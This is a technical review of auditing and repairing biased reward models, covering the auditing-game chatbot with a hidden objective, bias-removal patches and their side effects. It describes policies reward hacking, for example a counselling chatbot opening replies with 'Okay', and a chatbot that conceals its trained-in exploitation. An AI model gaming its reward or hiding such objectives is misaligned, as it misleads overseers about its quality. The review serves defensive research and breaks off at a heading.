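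The game is also an imperfect guide to auditing a reward model because its target was a chatbot and its data contained no preference pairs. Documents in the data stated the secret outright, listing the errors one by one. In real preference data, a bias appears only as a slight imbalance across thousands of pairs, which no keyword search would find.

### The public replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the chatbot from Llama 3.3 70B and released both the model and its training data. Asking the original model to complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely revealed the errors 11.4% of the time. In the replication, the same prompt almost never worked after the final stage of training, and neither did automated interrogation.

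With access to the weights, Sheshadri and colleagues found one sparse feature that was active both when the chatbot exploited an error and when it read the synthetic documents. The autoencoder came from the ordinary Llama model, so finding the feature didn't require training one on those documents. But in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and they didn't run a blind game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know what to look for.

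Later audits of the replication got further without its training data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the chatbot with ordinary Llama on unrelated web text to find the words whose scores as a possible next word had risen most often. The list began with many variants of "AI", followed by words such as "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and "atomic". They count words related to at least a third of the 52 errors, which is generous because they matched the words to a list of errors they already had. For example, they count "JavaScript" as a hit for an error about semicolons in JavaScript code, which an auditor could hardly have guessed from the word. Still, "AI" and "chocolate" would have given Team 4 a starting point.

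In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used the weights to add a removable set of parameters that makes the chatbot review its own answers honestly. They trained these parameters on other kinds of misbehaviour, with no examples of the 52 errors. The modified chatbot flagged 96.6% of answers that exploited an error and wrongly flagged 4.7% of clean ones. The unmodified chatbot did not admit to any of the exploits, and ordinary Llama caught 46.1% of them when it read the same answers. In some reviews, the modified chatbot also named the invented error, for example that reward models favour answers that give a country's population in brackets.

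These results weaken the case that the training data were necessary, at least for a chatbot. They are less useful for a reward model with a linear head, because it doesn't produce next-word scores to compare or written reviews. Both methods might work on a language model trained as a judge.

### Substitutes for the missing data

An auditor without the developer's data can use public preference datasets or pay people to label new pairs. Public datasets work best for open reward models whose developers say they trained on them, since the auditor can then read the actual labels. For a closed model, they are a poor guide to its annotators' preferences. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF, and a private dataset could show either effect. Public data can still suggest possible biases to test by querying the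 model, and provide realistic prompts for those tests.

Collecting new labels lets the auditor choose the pairs. The auditor can ask people to compare two equally accurate answers of different lengths, rather than whatever responses a chatbot happens to produce. About 135 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a preference if people truly favor one kind of answer 62% of the time. The auditor can also record every vote and ask for reasons. The result shows what these people prefer, which the auditor needs to know to call a score a bias, but not what the developer's annotators preferred or whether they were following instructions.

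New pairs can also be used for training, but they don't guarantee a sound reward model even when the original data are available. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a team that watched a policy exploit the team's reward model, built about 15,000 pairs targeting those exploits and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs. When the team trained a policy on it, the policy's results on a separate benchmark rose at first and then fell while its reward kept climbing, as had happened with the old reward model.

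## Patching a reward model from outside

The easiest repairs require no more access than finding the flaw did. A patcher who sees only the scores can correct them before a training run uses them. A patcher who has the weights can change how the model computes the scores and, with enough preference pairs, can train the model further or replace it.

### Correcting the scores

Some flaws can be fixed without statistics. If a reward model overrates triple spaces, a line of code can collapse repeated spaces in every response before the model scores it. Extra spaces then have no effect on the score, so training creates no incentive to add them. This works only for features that a rule can remove without changing the response's meaning.

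A rule can't shorten an answer without cutting content, so length needs another approach. The patcher can estimate how much the score depends on length and subtract that amount, which researchers call post-hoc calibration:

corrected score = r − k · (length in tokens / 100)

The patcher can estimate k, the number of points the reward model adds per 100 tokens, by scoring counterfactual pairs that contain the same answer with and without padding. If 200 tokens of empty padding raise the score by 0.6 points on average, k is 0.3. The correction subtracts from a numerical score, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only rankings.

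Fitting k to ordinary responses avoids the rewriting but can give a badly wrong value. Suppose a reward model ignores length. It scores two answers to a quick factual question, 100 and 200 tokens long, at 1 each, and two travel plans, 500 and 600 tokens long, at 5 each. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.94 points per 100 tokens. Correcting for that slope makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.94 points below the shorter one, a bias the reward model never had. Comparing only answers to the same prompt would have given the correct k of 0.

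Fein and colleagues observed much the same thing when they compared their own method with a published calibration that fits one relationship between length and score across all prompts. They fitted the calibration on 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others, with 64 responses to each. Across the pooled responses, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models ended up penalising longer answers. When they used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both depend on comparisons within a prompt, so a patcher should fit the correction within prompts.

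### Averaging several reward models

A patcher who can get scores from several reward models can average them. If one model in three overrates an answer by 3 points and the other two score it correctly, the average overrates it by only 1. The patcher doesn't have to know what the flaw is, but has to score every response with all three models.

The scores need a common scale before they are combined. Fein and colleagues found that on RewardBench 2, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was 2.8 points for Allen AI's model and 20.2 for one of Skywork's. A plain average of the two models' scores would therefore mostly follow Skywork's.

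Averaging reward models' scores can't remove a bias that all the models share. Of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, an older one rewards padding while the newer ones penalise it, so an average would partly cancel the length bias. All five penalise expressions of uncertainty, and so would their average. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Pathmanathan and Huang cite, fairly conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

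### Rewriting a judge's instructions

When the grader is a language model, the patcher may be able to patch it by changing its instructions alone. He et al. used GPT-5 mini to grade explanations of reward model behaviour and told it not to reward "generic fluency, polished wording, or length by itself". A patcher could add a similar sentence for any bias that can be put into words, and delete it if it does harm.

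A judge may not follow the sentence, or may overapply it and penalise detail that the user needs. The patcher should test the old and new instructions on two sets of pairs, one in which the longer answer is only padded and one in which it is better. For a bias toward the first or last response, combining the judge's verdicts from both orders is more reliable than asking it to ignore the order.

Some services fix the instructions on their own servers. An outsider can then only recommend a new wording.

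### Removing a direction from the hidden state

With the weights, a patcher can remove a bias from the hidden state h before it reaches the reward head. The usual method finds the bias's direction by a difference of means:

1. Collect responses that have the attribute and similar ones that lack it.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the hidden state that enters the head.
3. Average each group and subtract one average from the other.
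4. Divide the result by its length to get a direction p of length 1.

The patcher then subtracts from every hidden state the part that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The strength α is 1 for complete removal. Because the head is linear, changing every hidden state in this way has the same effect as changing the head once:

w′ = w − α(w · p)p

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and long answers average (1.4, 1.2) while short ones average (1.1, 0.8). The difference is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). If the head w is (2, 1), then w · p = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2p from w gives an edited head of (0.8, −0.6).

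| Response | Hidden state | Score with the old head | Removed | Score with the edited head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | (1.5, 0.2) | 3.2 | 2.12 | 1.08 |
| Wrong and long | (1.0, 1.5) | 3.5 | 3.60 | −0.10 |

The edit reverses the ranking, so the correct answer now scores higher than the wrong one. Any α above about 0.2 would do this, so complete removal isn't necessary for this pair. The edit also removes whatever else lies along p. If accurate answers tend to be longer in the patcher's sample, p will partly represent accuracy, and the edited model will reward accuracy less.

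Researchers have reason to control how strongly a patch weakens an unwanted association. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) weaken such an association in image classifiers by changing a single weight. They argue that these associations are sometimes useful, since a sea background does make it more likely that a bird is a seagull. An answer's length may be a similar clue to its quality, because a very short answer to a complicated question has probably left something out.

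### Which biases yielded

Fein and colleagues tried difference-of-means removal on five reward models: three from Skywork, one from Allen AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They built most of the directions from about 500 examples per dataset. These examples needed no preference labels, only text with and without the attribute.

The length test used school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, both averaging under 200 words, and then padded the correct one to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the repair.

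| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model had been scoring correct answers higher because they were long, and without that cue its accuracy is no better than chance. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers tried to train out the preference for length, and the models now sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The patch removed nearly all of this bias in two of them but left most of it in Skywork's Llama model.

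To test the effect of expressed uncertainty, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. Before the repair, this cut an average of 22.6 percentage points from the share of correct answers that scored higher than incorrect ones. After the repair, the loss was under 2 points in every model, and in two models the hedged answers did slightly better than the plain ones. The repair also weakened a legitimate preference for plain correct answers over hedged ones. On questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model originally showed this preference 99.8% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, but only 69.6% of the time after the repair.

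A patch strength that helps one reward model can hurt another, even when both have the same size and the same bias. In a related experiment, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the label each model preferred matched the answer's correctness. With the strength α at 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen model but fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for Allen AI's model. With α at 0.5, the correlation for Allen AI's model improved to 0.33.

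Fein and colleagues also count position among the biases this method reduces, which is a generous reading of their results. In multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but three other models improved by only one to three points, and Skywork's Llama model hardly changed.

In a separate test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden state whether an answer was long. In Allen AI's model, its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, close to guessing, after they removed a single direction. Length is easy to remove because nearly everything a linear method could read about it lay along that direction. In the smallest Skywork model, the AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so that model stores length in more than one direction and would need several removed.

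### Which biases resisted

Fein and colleagues tried to patch sycophancy in reward models but did not succeed. To measure it, they added to each question a line in which the user suggested an answer. On questions that a model had got right without the suggestion, a wrong suggestion led it to prefer the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. To patch it, they built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user, and removed that direction.

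On BIG-Bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, this cut the rate at which wrong suggestions misled Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the rate at which correct suggestions fixed answers the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the maths questions, Allen AI's model got worse in both ways. Wrong suggestions misled it 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and correct ones fixed its wrong answers 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%. A user's opinion is often good evidence about the answer, and the direction contains that evidence as well as the flattery.

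The other bias that was hard to remove concerns writing style. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the response's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Removing one direction did not reliably make the styles harder to tell apart, so the researchers concluded that a single edit wouldn't fix this bias.

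### The cost to ordinary accuracy

On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1% before any repair. The average fell to 69.3% with each of three repairs: removing the length direction, removing the position directions, and removing all of these together with uncertainty. It stayed at 70.1% when only uncertainty was removed. Fein and colleagues conclude that the repairs do no significant harm. But their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread between the five best models on the leaderboard. The small measured losses are therefore better evidence for their conclusion than the passed test.

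A patch can also shrink the gaps between scores, which affects training but doesn't show up in accuracy. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. If all the gaps shrank by the same factor, keeping the same penalty strength β would have the effect of making it nearly four times as large, and the chatbot would move much less from its starting point. Anyone who installs such a patch should therefore rescale the scores.

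The repair carried over to choosing among responses. Using a length direction built from the longest and shortest responses to 293 general prompts lowered the average correlation between length and score within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. With quality adjusted for length, four reward models then chose better responses than before, and Allen AI's chose worse ones. On maths problems, accuracy in best-of-64 selection rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. Accuracy for the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

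### Learning a set of edits in advance

Difference-of-means removal requires the patcher to name the bias first. BiasReducer (Liu et al., September 2026) prepares edits for seven attributes (length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy) and then chooses among them. It changes only the reward head.

The method trains a small encoder to represent each attribute as one number, z. It then finds the direction C in which the hidden state tends to move across ordinary responses as z rises, and edits the head:

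w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

With λ at 1, this is the same removal as before, with a different way of finding the direction. For each attribute, the program picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points.

The effect of an edit depended heavily on how the direction was found. This kind of encoder comes with a decoder that already has a direction for each attribute. When Liu and colleagues edited the head along those directions, accuracy on three tests rose by about half a point. A single edit along the directions described above raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. A feature that helps an auditor interpret a reward model may therefore be a poor guide to repairing it.

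To patch a model for a new set of prompts and responses, the program ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each and how much each edit would change them. It needs no preference labels for this step, and 100 responses were usually enough to make the same choice as the full set. One version applies the top-ranked edit and another combines up to four. These are the average accuracies of five reward models with the combined edits, alongside two fine-tuning methods:

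| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned on pairs recombined from public data | Fine-tuned on attribute rewrites | Edited head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

The edited heads had the highest accuracy in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were two models on JudgeBiasBench, where the first kind of fine-tuning was more accurate by 1.6 and 3.7 points.

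These benchmarks favour a repair that makes style matter less. RM-Bench-Hard contains only pairs in which the better response has the plainer style, and Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the response that was shorter and no more heavily formatted. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would get every pair in Arena-StyleConflict right. The results show that the edits weakened the biases. The 2-point limit is the main protection against damage elsewhere.

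Liu and colleagues also trained two small chatbots with one of the reward models, once using the original version and once using the edited one. Qwen3 4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. A Claude judge also rated the answers higher after training with the edited version, at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the edit made no real difference to quality, but the share of sycophantic answers fell from 11% to 3%.

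An outsider without the original training data could apparently do all of this, since the method learned its edits from a public set of 80,000 preference pairs released by Skywork. The evidence is weaker if the five reward models were trained on those same pairs. Liu and colleagues removed about 10,000 pairs that overlapped with the benchmarks, but describe no such check against the models' training data. Skywork also made one of the five models, so some overlap is quite possible. Outsiders cannot check the InternLM2 model for overlap, because its training pairs are private. Overlap would also weaken the 2-point limit, since accuracy on pairs a model was trained on is a poor measure of its accuracy on new pairs. A patcher can avoid the problem by measuring the loss on pairs that people labelled after the reward model came out.

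### Fine-tuning on pairs the auditor makes

Editing the head can't correct a flaw that the hidden state mixes with something useful, as sycophancy shows. Further training can change the layers below. He and colleagues used counterfactual tests to look for biases in three open reward models, and then turned what they found into training data:

1. For each bias, take 500 pairs from a public preference dataset.
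2. Have GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response, changing as little else as possible.
3. Have GPT-4o check, in a separate call, that the preferred response is still better and that only the rewritten one shows the bias.
4. Mix the surviving pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and train the reward model on both.

The checks left between 528 and 811 pairs per model. The researchers trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. A single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory was enough. To test whether the special pairs mattered, they also trained each model on ordinary pairs alone, using as many pairs as in the full mixture. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test for biases, and JudgeBench tests general ability. Each table cell shows accuracy before training, after training on ordinary pairs, and after training on the mixture.

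| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork (Qwen3 1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The special pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which gained very little from either kind. A patcher with an older reward model might therefore train it on better public data before making any pairs.

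Patching also trains the patcher's judgement of what counts as a bias into the reward model. One of the six biases that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B was a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". Penalising invented figures is sensible, but a few hundred pairs that do so could also teach a model to dislike honest caution, the bias Fein and colleagues were trying to remove. Adding pairs in which the cautious answer is better would guard against this.

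### Why the ordinary pairs matter

REFORM, the method of Pathmanathan and Huang, searches for good and bad responses that a reward model scores wrongly and turns them into new training pairs. Training an existing reward model on those pairs alone, with no ordinary pairs mixed in, cut its accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 68.75% to 51.51%, which is close to guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's hidden states raised accuracy only to 52.32%.

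Training a new reward model on the original data plus the new pairs kept accuracy at 67.01%. On average, the new model resisted padding, repetition and misspellings better than the old one, though it did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. With 512 test pairs, the difference between 68.75% and 67.01% could be chance, but the fall to 51.51% is too large for that.

He and colleagues may have avoided such a collapse by mixing in ordinary pairs. This isn't certain, because the two experiments also differ in their reward models, data and training settings. But public pairs are free, so leaving them out is a needless risk. An outsider can't repeat REFORM exactly, because REFORM builds its new pairs from the 5% of the original training pairs that the reward model fits best. Public pairs that the model scores correctly by a wide margin are the obvious replacement.

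The published results don't show whether fine-tuning is better than editing the head. He and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested RM-Mistral-7B on JudgeBiasBench, and their patched versions scored 74.5% and 76.6%, respectively. But the unpatched model scored 69.0% in one paper and 63.2% in the other, probably because Liu and colleagues used only the seven subsets about superficial quality. Liu and colleagues also found that the edited heads beat fine-tuning on attribute rewrites, but they ran that baseline themselves, and its rewrites targeted a fixed list of attributes instead of biases found in each model.

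### Storing corrections beside a frozen model

A patcher can also leave the reward model unchanged and keep a list of places where its score is too high. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) develops this method for simulated robots, whose learned rewards can favour unwanted behaviour such as standing in an odd pose instead of walking.

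Each correction, or suppression patch, records the model's internal representation of one bad case, a width σ and a strength η. When the model scores something new, the program measures the distance d between its representation and the stored one. With a single patch, the new score is

r′ = r − λ · η · e^(−d²/2σ²)

With λ at 4 and both η and σ at 1, an exact match loses 4 points, a case at distance 1 loses 2.4, and one at distance 3 loses 0.04. When several patches overlap, the program adds their effects and caps the total at λ. The full method also weights each patch by which part of the model handles the case, and keeps the final reward within fixed limits. The program looks up only the patches stored near the new case to save time.

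Before accepting a patch, the program checks whether it would lower the reward for a protected set of good behaviour, and if so, rejects or narrows the patch. Each patch also carries a record of where it came from, so a patcher can later delete one correction without disturbing the others. It is harder to remove individual corrections from any of the other repairs that change a model's behaviour internally.

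Nobody appears to have tried this on a language reward model. The hidden state that enters the reward head would be a natural place to store the patches, but a good and a bad answer to the same prompt may lie close together there, and a patch on the bad one would then lower the score of the good one. The method suits a flaw confined to a few kinds of response. A preference for length affects almost every response, so correcting it would take an enormous number of patches. The patches can only lower scores, so they can't raise the score of a good answer that scores too low. Malomgré and Simoens note that when a fixed rule that takes little compute can detect the problem, running the rule each time may be simpler.

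### Training a new reward model

Full retraining is the only repair that needs the original preference data or a full replacement for it. But it lets the patcher correct the labels and choose a different base model. Changing the base model may be the only way to avoid a bias that came from pretraining.

Patching a reward model doesn't have to take much more data than the developer used. For one public dataset, REFORM added about 4,300 pairs to the original 42,537. An older method, RRM, expanded the same dataset to 340,296 pairs, and Pathmanathan and Huang found that their own REFORM model was more robust on average. These figures apply only if the patcher has the original pairs.

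Without the original training data, the patcher can start from public preference data, but the resulting reward model will favour different responses from the developer's. The patcher can instead label new pairs with the old reward model, correct the labels that show the flaw, and train a copy on the result. The copy should keep more of the old model's behaviour, including any flaws the patcher hasn't noticed. Either way, the new model needs its own audit, since a policy may learn to exploit it too.

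| Repair | What the patcher must hold | Examples needed | Computing | How to undo it | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Numerical scores | Padded pairs, or several responses to each of a few hundred prompts | Almost none | Stop subtracting | Can overcorrect within prompts if fitted across them |
| Averaging | Scores from several reward models | A sample for rescaling | One scoring per model | Go back to one model | Shared biases remain |
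| New judge instructions | Control of the instructions | Pairs for testing the wording | Almost none | Restore the old wording | May penalise useful detail |
| Removing a direction | Weights | About 500 texts with and without the attribute | One pass over the texts | Restore the old head | Smaller score gaps; loses useful signals mixed with the bias |
| BiasReducer | Weights | About 67,000 public preference pairs, plus rewrites | One pass over the pairs and a small encoder to train | Restore the old head | Up to 2 points of accuracy, by design |
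| Fine-tuning on made pairs | Weights | 500 to 800 made pairs and as many ordinary ones | One 40 GB GPU | Remove the added weights | Up to 1.3 points on JudgeBench; near-guessing in one test without ordinary pairs |
| Suppression patches | Weights | One confirmed failure per patch, and a protected set | A lookup at each scoring | Delete the patch | Untested on language; only lowers scores |
| Full retraining | A base model and a full preference dataset | Tens of thousands of labelled pairs or more | A full training run | Return to the old model | 1.7 points of accuracy in one test; possible new flaws |

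## Checking that a patch worked

People who patch a reward model usually check the patch first by repeating the test that exposed the flaw. A length correction will nearly always pass this test on responses like those it was fitted to, because fitting removes the link between length and score in such responses. A higher benchmark score is stronger evidence, but it also comes from a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training writes new ones and increasingly produces whatever the patched reward model scores highly.

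A patched reward model's benchmark results can differ widely from its results in training a chatbot. BiasReducer, the head-editing method of Liu and colleagues, raised the share of Arena-StyleConflict pairs in which RM-Mistral-7B picked the preferred response from 20% to 56%. But a small Llama chatbot trained with the edited reward model gave no better answers than one trained with the original.

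Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting bad patches, but they don't predict policy quality well enough to justify approving a patch. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues optimised policies against ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

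### What a patch can do to a chatbot

Suppose a reward model gives extra points for length and for a confident tone, and a patch removes the points for length. The policy can still earn extra points by sounding confident. If its longer answers contained most of its caveats, shortening those answers will also make it sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a patch for one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

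The check compares two policies, one trained on the original scores and one on the patched scores. It classifies the outcome by whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted attribute other than the targeted one drifted.

| True quality | No other unwanted attribute drifts | Another one drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
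| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their definition of a contaminated success counts drift in either direction, so a length patch that also reduced flattery would qualify. An auditor should report the direction of the drift as well as the label.

Overcorrection has two causes. The patch may be too strong, or it may remove something useful, as when a length penalty discourages complete answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest telling these apart by applying the patch at several partial strengths. If any of them gives better quality than no patch, the full patch was too strong. If none does, weakening the patch won't help.

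Whether a patch works can also depend on the responses used to fit it. On the same reward model, a patch fitted to human judgements may work while one fitted to an AI judge's verdicts fails.

### Why no audit score can separate these outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the audit. To prove this, they construct four chatbots for which the same patch has four different effects.

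Suppose responses vary in length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and only accuracy matters. The reward model adds up all three, and the patch removes length from the sum. If the attributes follow normal distributions and β is 1, training raises the average of each attribute by its covariance with the score. When accuracy and confidence are uncorrelated, average accuracy rises by 1 plus the correlation between accuracy and length before the patch, and by exactly 1 after it. The patch therefore changes average accuracy by minus that correlation, and average confidence by minus the correlation between confidence and length.

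These correlations come from the reference model, the policy's starting point, and they can differ from one chatbot to another:

| Starting chatbot | Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Patch's effect on confidence | Patch's effect on accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
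| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so the patch lowers confidence there.) The reward model, the patch and the audit responses are the same in all four rows, so the audit scores are too. Only the starting chatbot differs, and the audit includes none of that chatbot's responses.

The proof depends on that last condition. If the auditor samples responses from the reference model and knows β, they can estimate what the ideal policy would produce by weighting each response by e^(score/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely writes, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight.

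The theorem shows that a patch can fail undetected, but not how often this happens. Although its setting is simple, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that some audit score always works.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor who has responses from both trained policies, a measure of true quality and a list of unwanted attributes can identify the outcome correctly. The result follows almost directly from the definitions. Those inputs are hard to get in practice, because developers train reward models for tasks where true quality is hard to measure, and the list may omit the attribute that drifts.

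### The length-penalty experiment

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, in which Wang and colleagues had found preferences for triple spaces and invented details. Lamparth's group subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response and ran each setting with four random seeds.

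The researchers trained the chatbots with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each run took 600 steps. The researchers then gave the chatbots 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the chatbot also had to state the probability that its answer was correct.

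| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

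Responses became shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But with the penalty of 8, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while the chatbot became slightly more confident. A patcher who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have missed both changes and called the patch a success. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty must be responsible. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

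Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. The harm is clear, but the evidence for substitution is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, much less than accuracy fell. The researchers did not measure refusals or test whether the reward model's scores for confident answers caused the rise. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

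The penalty was also not fitted to a measured bias. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already tends to give padded answers lower scores, so a penalty fitted to counterfactual pairs is unlikely to have subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do damage that standard measures miss. It is weaker evidence about carefully fitted patches, and it covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

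### Thirty published patches

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning, and none had enough reported evidence to show that it worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 were tested on an optimised policy with reported gains in quality, but without reported results for drift across a stated list of other attributes. The remaining 13 were not tested for their effect on the policy's true quality. None of the 30 were tested for their effect on the policy's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to affect it by discouraging caveats.

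The patches may still have worked, but the tests didn't rule out the alternatives. Lamparth and colleagues found two of the five failures by retesting the methods. One was the length calibration from the previous section. When they used the calibrated scores to pick the best of several answers to general prompts, the results got worse for two of five reward models and better for two others. On maths problems, one reward model lost 3.6 points of accuracy. The other failure was the direction-removal method that Lamparth had helped Fein develop. It counts as a failure because of the one reward model that chose worse answers after the repair.

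The evaluation of BiasReducer came closer to a full check than most. Liu and colleagues tested its edits with best-of-N and in training, and measured length, unnecessary verbosity, sycophancy and quality. But BiasReducer has edits for length, verbosity and sycophancy, and they didn't report whether the chatbots became more confident or refused more often.

### A reward model exploited twice

Even retraining on known exploits may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a clinical counselling chatbot whose reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. The chatbot's score on a separate benchmark, which rates counselling conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 late in training, while its reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a parallel experiment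 on story writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The team's remedy, Dynalize, looks for exploits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may write one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model checks every response against the current penalties, and each match lowers the response's score by half a point. With Dynalize, the counselling chatbot peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 late in training. Two other AI judges also rated it above the chatbot trained without penalties.

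Dynalize found 20 exploits in the counselling run, and the team used them to build the extra training pairs mentioned earlier. Each pair contained a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. A new policy still exploited the retrained reward model.

The team describes the 15 exploits found with the new reward model as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some look new, such as curt one-word sign-offs and asking how an exercise felt before the client had tried it. But "stacked multi-part questions" is on both lists, and at least five others closely resemble earlier entries, including restating the client's words before asking a question. The lists also vary when the reward model stays the same, as a run with the old reward model and longer conversations produced 13 exploits, which only partly matched the original 20.

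The experiment is therefore good evidence that a retrained reward model can still be exploited, but weaker evidence that the policy had to find new exploits, because some of the old flaws may have survived. An auditor could check this by comparing how often each old exploit appears in replies from policies trained on the old reward model and policies trained on the new one.

### A procedure for checking a patch

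These results suggest a check in seven steps:

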